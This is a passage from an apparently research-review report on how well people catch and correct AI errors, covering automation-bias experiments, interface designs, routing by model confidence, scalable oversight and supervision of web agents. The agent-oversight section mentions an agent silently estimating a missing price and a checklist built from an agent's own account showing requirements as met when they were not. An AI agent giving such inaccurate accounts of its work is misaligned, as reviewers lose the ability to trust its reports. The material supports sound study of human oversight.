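|---|---|
| Participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one | Fewer rejections, so more errors missed but fewer right figures rejected; accuracy 68%, compared with 66% |
| The first three figures were all wrong instead of all right | No meaningful effect |
| The most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful effect |
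| Participants had a more favourable attitude to AI (measured, not assigned) | More errors missed and lower accuracy |

In the study by Beck and colleagues, having to type a replacement discouraged people from rejecting figures, which matters for any system where accepting takes one click and correcting takes several. But their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison and no different after controlling for other factors. People who have to supply a replacement may be less likely to reject a figure on a vague suspicion, and some of the figures they would otherwise have rejected are right.

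The bonus may have failed because it was small and few could win it. Participants may also have been trying already, and trying harder may not help someone who lacks the knowledge. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One figure was right for a technical reason that few participants would have known, and only 21% accepted it. No group read the tables without suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

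In Beck and colleagues' study, attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Some participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. The more sceptical of them missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The study did not assign attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers.

Scepticism also had an unusual advantage in this task, because most of the figures were wrong. Accepting all seven would have scored 43%, and rejecting all seven would have scored 57%. By the break-even rule, a sceptic's extra rejections improve accuracy here if the share of errors caught rises by more than 0.75 times as much as the share of right figures rejected. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the share of errors caught would have to rise by more than 19 times as much as the share of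 right figures rejected. A team that picked sceptics to review a very accurate model could end up with worse decisions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors know more than online participants and have more reason to be careful. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice.

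Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

These figures don't show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. None of them worked without it, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored the wrong advice but still misdiagnosed the patient would also have contributed to the difference.

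Studies that compare levels of experience suggest expertise helps, but they differ on how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was right or wrong depending on which version of the survey the resident received.

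| Readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The machine's errors hardly affected the advanced residents in the second study, while the very experienced radiologists in the first lost almost half their accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' residents read a finished description of the scan, so they only had to know what the findings implied. The wrong estimates were also conspicuous, at least 33 percentage points off. Dratsch and colleagues' readers had to interpret the images themselves, and a suggestion can influence what a person thinks they see.

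With only ten residents at each level, the second study is too small to show how much training protects people. But the mistakes it found among junior residents would be dangerous in practice. When the AI gave the wrong risk for a cancer, the share of junior residents' recommendations that were correct fell from 92% to 48%. They gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, so they seem to have had some doubts without knowing enough to act on them. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1.

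Comparing people's answers before and after advice gives a clearer measure of harm. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), accuracy on cases where the AI was misleading fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art and from 51% to 44% among medical professionals judging skin conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

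Even experts are easier to mislead when the advice looks well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no citation, and 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also increased how often physicians adopted correct advice, from 34% to 77%. A citation is normally a good reason to believe something, so it is hard to call the physicians' mistakes plain carelessness.

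The way a model presents its answer may matter as much. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, using GPT-4's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. The radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when it was the only one offered, and in 63% to 80% when it was at the top of a list of five possibilities.

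### Rare errors and long runs of right answers

Errors were much more common in all these experiments than they would be with a good system. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, the advice given to the Pakistani physicians was wrong in half, and every grade the Greek teachers saw was wrong. A reviewer using a good system might see hundreds of correct outputs between errors, which changes both how strongly a suspicious detail suggests an error and how rewarding it is to look for such details.

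Suppose a certain oddity appears in 60% of a model's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, an output with this oddity has a 75% chance of being wrong:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.75.

If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the same calculation gives an 11% chance that the output is wrong. A reviewer would be right to reject the output in the first case and, if all mistakes are equally bad, to accept it in the second. People can therefore let more errors through as a model improves, even if their eyesight and attention stay the same. When a missed error would do serious harm, an 11% chance still justifies a second look.

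Reviewers are unlikely to stay as attentive when errors become rare, though. A reviewer who spends one minute per case and catches 60% of errors will catch one about every eight minutes when 20% of outputs are wrong, but only one about every 167 minutes when 1% are wrong. Few people can search carefully for almost three hours without finding an error, and looking less closely will seem harmless.

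A long run of right answers also makes a model look safer than it may be. Even 200 in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%, and they reveal little about unusual cases that did not come up. In many jobs, people can't even be sure that the answers were right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that physicians often don't learn whether a diagnosis was correct. If nobody reports the errors that a reviewer missed, the outputs they accepted will all seem correct to them.

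The experimental evidence on early impressions is mixed. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and radiologists then followed many wrong ones. But no comparison group began with errors, so the correct start may not have been the cause. Beck and colleagues did vary the opening and found no effect, although three tables may be too few to change how much people trust a system. They cite earlier work by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

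None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how reviewers behave over weeks of nearly perfect output. Finding out would take a lot of reviewing, since at a 1% error rate a reviewer would have to judge 1,000 cases to see about ten errors.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject right answers, because they distrust the machine or are too sure of their own judgement. Distrust of algorithms is called algorithm aversion, and Beck and colleagues note that it tends to grow after people see an algorithm make a mistake, even when the algorithm outperforms people overall.

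Expertise seems to make reviewers more likely to keep their own answer when an AI disagrees. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the dermatology group kept 85% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with 67% for the art group. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group. The tasks were too different to compare the people directly, but a general reluctance to change one's mind would produce both results.

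*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar pattern within one task. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, professors who were ear specialists accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, and residents 80% to 84%. The final diagnosis was right in 96% of cases when clinicians accepted the recommendation and 32% when they rejected it. Even the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's recommendation. Overall the AI helped a great deal, as clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

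*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, found that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct initial decision to a wrong one despite a correct suggestion from the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. They also found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a faint shadow on an x-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to suspect pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be, because the same shadow could have misled both.

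If reviewers already trust the machine too little, a warning about automation bias could therefore lead them to reject even more of its correct answers. They need a way to tell correct answers from errors, which general advice to be sceptical doesn't provide.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that evaluate students' learning, so an AI grader like the one in the Greek experiment could qualify. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. For certain systems that identify people from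 biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether that amendment is in force, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

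Wrong advice lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. But a provider could meet a requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias without knowing how many errors they catch. To find that out, someone would have to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count both the errors reviewers miss and the right answers they overturn.

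## Which interface designs help reviewers catch and fix errors?

Letting reviewers edit a model's concepts helped little more than showing them the concepts, and machine help with editing rules mainly saved time. Other designs alter when reviewers see the machine's answer, what appears beside it, or which cases they review.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may never form their own opinion. One remedy is to hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which they can then keep or change. Designers call this kind of feature a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before continuing. It is meant to counter anchoring and hasty acceptance.

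*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such features using photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. In one version, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online.

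| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the repair rate, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, probably because false overrides rose too. The paper doesn't report the false override rate, but the average accuracies imply that it rose from about 28% to 33%, given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Even with forcing, the repair rate was lower than the false override rate, and it would have needed to be three times as high as that rate for overriding to break even. Accepting every suggestion would have been at least 18 percentage points more accurate than using either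 kind of interface.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the job unaided, so it may cancel most of the time the machine was supposed to save.

Participants handled the AI's errors best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least, so choosing a design by satisfaction survey could easily lead to the wrong choice. Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who said they enjoy demanding mental work, acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant.

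*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not significantly change how well they used the AI's advice. People who answered reflective questions about the advice still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

Recording a judgement may also make people defend it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. This pattern remained after accounting for who was right, so confidence probably makes people more likely to keep their first answers even when they are wrong.

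### Showing explanations

An explanation gives reasons for the machine's answer, such as the features that influenced it or a written argument, in the hope that reviewers will spot bad reasoning. But *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

When the AI was wrong, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study did far worse with an explained suggestion than with no AI. However, no group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the suggestion alone may have caused the errors. The used-car experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of explanations, although its explanations came with separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications. People who saw this fuller display accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, which raised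 team accuracy because most of the answers were right.

Explanations may help reviewers more when they make an answer quick to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when checking it took less mental effort than solving the problem. For example, a system can support its answer that a contract allows early termination by quoting the clause, which a reviewer can read in seconds. If it instead shows only that "contract length" had a weight of 0.4, the reviewer has nothing to compare with the contract.

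### Showing sources and uncertainty

Links to sources are meant to help reviewers catch invented or misread facts, but reviewers can mistake the presence of a source for proof. In the earlier experiment with physicians, citations made correct advice more persuasive but also led many physicians to abandon correct answers for wrong ones. Checking a source takes extra time on every case, so busy reviewers will often skip it.

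Displaying the machine's uncertainty is meant to show reviewers where to look. *Engaging with AI* reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed its right answers more and its wrong answers less. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence percentage to uncertain suggestions.

Such a percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the machine is right in 80% of the cases where it gives its answer an 80% chance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested calibrated percentages on online participants, who could search the web while judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, supplied the probability that each statement was true.

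Participants who didn't see this probability judged 68.9% of statements correctly and took 48 seconds each. With the probability shown, participants judged 72.3% correctly in 45 seconds each. A simpler display with only three possible percentages worked just as well, with 72.5% judged correctly. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability indicated certainty than when it was 50%. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means participants spend the least time checking the AI's most confident errors.

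### Training, warnings and rewards

There is little direct evidence on whether training helps reviewers. The trial with physicians in Pakistan can't show whether their training helped. A specific warning, such as the message about unusual rooms in the apartment-price experiments, may be more useful than general advice to be sceptical.

Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that training should address reviewers' overconfidence in their own judgement. Their participants gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing the slight neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Feedback alone did not fix the overconfidence, since participants saw the right answer after every statement. The professional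 radiologists in an earlier study by two of the same researchers gave the AI too little weight, so they would need different training.

Rewarding accuracy might make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were rewarded for accuracy sought AI advice less and answered more accurately. The paper also cites research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. But the bonus had no meaningful effect in the emissions-table experiment, where everyone saw the AI's figures whether they wanted to or not.

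### Sending each case to the machine, a person or both

Routing lets the machine settle some cases and sends the rest to people, so reviewers can't change correct answers to wrong ones in the cases they never see. Choosing which cases to send is difficult because people may try less hard or trust the machine differently once the mix changes. Testing every possible arrangement would be impractical.

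Agarwal and colleagues' solution is to measure one curve, *V*(*x*). This is the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Each case should go to whichever is more accurate, which gives

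expected accuracy = average over all cases of max(*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*).

According to the curve, people did better than the AI alone when the AI put the probability between 33% and 69%. At 57%, for example, the AI alone would have been right 57% of the time and people 64%, so the case should go to a person. At 81%, the AI would have been right 81% of the time and people 79%, so the case should go to the AI.

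The shape of the curve *V* also determines whether telling people the AI's exact probability improves their accuracy. Suppose the probability is 0.4 in half of the cases and 0.6 in the other half. If people see the exact figures, their average accuracy is ½*V*(0.4) + ½*V*(0.6). If they learn only the average, it is *V*(0.5). Exact figures lead to higher accuracy when the curve bends upwards, as it did in this experiment.

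If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the designer arrived at it, then *V* contains everything the designer needs to know about human behaviour to predict the accuracy of any arrangement without testing it. Economists therefore call *V* a sufficient statistic.

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 participants, who judged 30 statements each. They then tested their predictions on about 2,000 new participants.

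| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 73.3% | None |
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People, with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
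| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that took no human time. The best arrangement was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they still judged made no significant difference, since it gave little information about those cases.

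Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. People who didn't see the AI's probability did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. That breaks the assumption, but not enough to change which design to choose.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers applied the same curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, with web access. It was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every case while seeing the model's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The researchers predicted these effects of human involvement from how people responded to GPT-4o and ran no new experiment with people. The model may also be more accurate than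 its score, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

Reviewers cannot fix errors that the machine makes confidently, because routing never sends them those cases. An organisation that uses routing would still need people to check a random sample of the automated decisions to find these errors and to confirm that the machine's probabilities remain calibrated. If some errors are much worse than others, it would also need to measure expected harm instead of accuracy.

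### Protocols for judging stronger models

Routing cases to people assumes that people are better than the machine on some of them. Scalable oversight is the study of how people could evaluate systems that know more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise deferred to the model.

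A person and a model can score higher together than either would alone if the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not the person knows them. Together they will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

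The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed. They found no such pattern in a second task with questions about long stories, where participants didn't have time to read the story and could rarely have known the answer already.

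They also ran two experiments with models from 2023. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a one-round version of a debate, were right 73% of the time.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers.

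The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. In the cases GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the AI-written questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

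These results come from two simple protocols and older models, so they provide little evidence about longer debates or expert judges. But they show that a new protocol should be expected to outperform simply accepting the model's answers.

### Supervising agents on long tasks

An AI agent that books tickets or gathers information may take dozens of steps. A reviewer can approve its plan before it starts, approve individual actions as they come up, or inspect its work afterwards. For later inspection, most systems provide a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons.

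*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing interface, which combines all three kinds of review. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer.

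The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
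| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments suggest that flowcharts do have a real problem. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the process while hiding mistakes within a step.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this interface with the ordinary trace on the same tasks. Half of the results participants checked were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface. Accuracy differed only because they rejected two correct results with the old interface.

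The new design helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when people missed an error, they were more confident in the result with the new design, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist may have caused this, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark.

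### Approving plans, approving actions and reviewing afterwards

Approving a plan is quick and can catch a misunderstanding before it does any harm. But reviewers can't tell from a plan what the agent will do when it fails to find a ticket price. People also change their minds once they see what is available.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to read plans more critically. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group had to do neither.

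According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who saw them accepted fewer errors than people who saw the what-if questions, but did not differ significantly from the control group. Another statistical model links the questions about assumptions to lower accuracy than no questions. However, that model reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in it. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful.

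Approving actions is the only one of the three that can stop a specific harmful step, such as a payment, just before it happens. But it takes too much time if the agent asks too often. Forty approvals of ten seconds each would take almost seven minutes, while participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study reviewed a finished task in less than four minutes. Their agent therefore asks only before actions it can't undo. This rule would not catch the aquarium mistake, because estimating a price does nothing irreversible. Participants also wanted to suggest a different action when the agent asked, instead of only accepting or refusing.

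Reviewing afterwards covers everything the agent did, but it comes too late to stop a wrong payment. It suits tasks such as gathering information, where a person can still discard the result. The studies did not compare the three kinds of review. For a task with real consequences, it would make sense to check the plan briefly, require approval for irreversible actions and spend most of the reviewing time on the result.

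### What reviewers need from the job

Even a good interface may fail if reviewers misunderstand their role. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had graded university work. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most reviewers began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's grade. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Forcing designs that make people decide first require nearly the same work. Reviewers may accept such a design more readily if it is used only on a small set of cases they understand to be important.

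The participants then designed their own interfaces. They wanted to filter the answers and concentrate on unusual ones or on students close to failing. They also wanted to know which kinds of question the AI graded badly. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it would encourage people to regrade everything. Other ideas included reminders to take breaks and a way to share odd answers with colleagues.

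Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into 12 considerations, such as varying the work, letting reviewers choose their methods and showing them the effect of their changes. Some of these conflict with accuracy. A friendly, human-like AI might make the job less lonely but also make its grades harder to question. Some participants preferred to check whichever answers were easiest or most fun, which are unlikely to contain the most errors. The workshops did not measure whether any of the proposed interfaces helped people catch mistakes.

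### Evidence for each design

| Design | Strength of the evidence | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding, waiting or clicking before seeing the AI's answer | Moderate for catching more errors; no gain in overall accuracy | 199 online participants; meal photographs; simulated AI right 75% of the time |
| Explanations | Mixed; they can increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike | Mostly online participants; everyday tasks such as judging used cars and apartment prices |
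| Links to sources | Moderate that they persuade; weak that they expose errors | 46 physicians; 12 technology workers reviewing an agent's results |
| Calibrated probabilities | Strong for one task | About 2,000 online participants; fact-checking with GPT-4o |
| Training and general warnings | Very weak; no comparison of trained and untrained reviewers | 44 physicians, all trained |
| Routing by the AI's confidence | Strong for one task; only predictions for newer models | The same fact-checking experiment |
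| AI-written arguments or research questions | No overall benefit in two experiments | 192 online participants and 106 freelancers; specialist questions; models from 2023 |
| Questions about a plan | Weak; no significant improvement on having no questions | 214 online participants; writing tasks |
| Approval of individual actions | No separate measure of accuracy | 12 technology workers using a web agent |
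| Checklist linked to an agent's trace | Weak; errors found faster but no more often, with more confidence in missed errors | 12 technology workers; eight finished tasks each |
| Filters and cues about the reviewer's role | Untested for accuracy | Workshops with 12 graders |

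## How much does correction improve results at work?

In most experiments, researchers know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors. At work, an organisation often learns only how the option it chose turned out. If a judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

Reviewers at work also choose which cases to change, and they may well pick the difficult ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary cases and 40% of difficult ones, and a reviewer who changes only the difficult cases lowers the error rate on them to 30%. The recorded error rate will be 30% where the reviewer stepped in and 5% everywhere else, so the reviewer will seem to have added errors despite reducing them. A fair test has to compare the same cases, or very similar ones, with and without the reviewer's changes.

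### Demand forecasts

Companies that supply goods to shops forecast how much of each product they will sell. Software usually makes the first forecast, and planners then adjust it, for example because they know about a coming promotion. Researchers can score each adjustment by comparing both forecasts with later sales. The comparison is imperfect because a planner who lowers a forecast may cause the product to run out, which reduces recorded sales and makes the lower forecast look better than it was.

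Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of the research, reports that adjustments cut average error in those three companies by 3.6 percentage points. This took a lot of work. Planners at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of their forecasts, and a pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on review meetings.

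Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news about an event, but make many small changes just to show they are doing their job. The finding is not a reason for planners to make their small changes bigger.

Upward adjustments were less reliable than downward ones. More than a third of them went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

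Their error measure probably exaggerates this contrast. Each error is a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but a forecast of 300 for a product that sells 100 is off by 200%. A ban would also prevent planners from accounting for promotions that raise sales, and Fildes and Goodwin don't consider it realistic for most companies.

At the fourth company, a retailer, planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so their figures were meant to be higher than likely sales. A researcher who treated these figures as sales forecasts could easily misjudge the planners' upward adjustments, which seemed to increase the average error from 32% to 65%. Nobody could say whether the adjustments were good stock decisions either, because the retailer had never decided what risk of running out it would accept.

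A later analysis is less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were the most helpful. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or only slightly informative cues.

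Companies can still get some value from imperfect judgement by processing it further. In the same analysis, a procedure that removed bias from the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a method that trains a model on planners' judgements to learn how much weight to give them. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than letting planners adjust the software's output.

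### Correcting an algorithm's inputs

The closest workplace parallel to correcting a concept comes from a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm manages stock using a demand forecast for each product. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a field experiment in which merchants could change the forecasts for some products but not others. When a merchant changed a forecast, the algorithm used the new forecast to manage stock, much as a concept bottleneck model predicts the species again after someone corrects a wing colour.

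Profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could change the forecasts. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and nearly all of the benefit came from the products that had earned the most the year before:

| Products, ranked by the previous year's gross margin | Effect of merchants' input on profit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | +0.50 |
| Next 10% | +0.23 |
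| Next 10% | +0.07 |
| Next 30% | No significant effect |
| Next 10% | −0.04 |
| Next 10% | −0.03 |
| Next 10% | −0.01 (borderline significance) |
| Bottom 10% | No significant effect |

Kesavan and colleagues interpret margin as a measure of motivation, since merchants have more reason to think carefully about products that earn a lot. But the merchants changed the forecasts of almost as many low-margin established products (79%) as high-margin ones (82%). The chain could therefore save them a lot of work, and slightly raise profit, by automating much of the lower-margin half of the range.

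Merchants were especially useful for the 521 products whose sales were still growing. Their changes cut the average squared error of those forecasts by about 60% but barely changed it for established products. A new product has little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, so a merchant who knows the market has more to add.

The paper's appendix also works out when changing a forecast helps. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is

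var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term is always positive, because every set of varying changes adds some scatter of its own. The changes reduce the variance only if they tend to go against the errors strongly enough that

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

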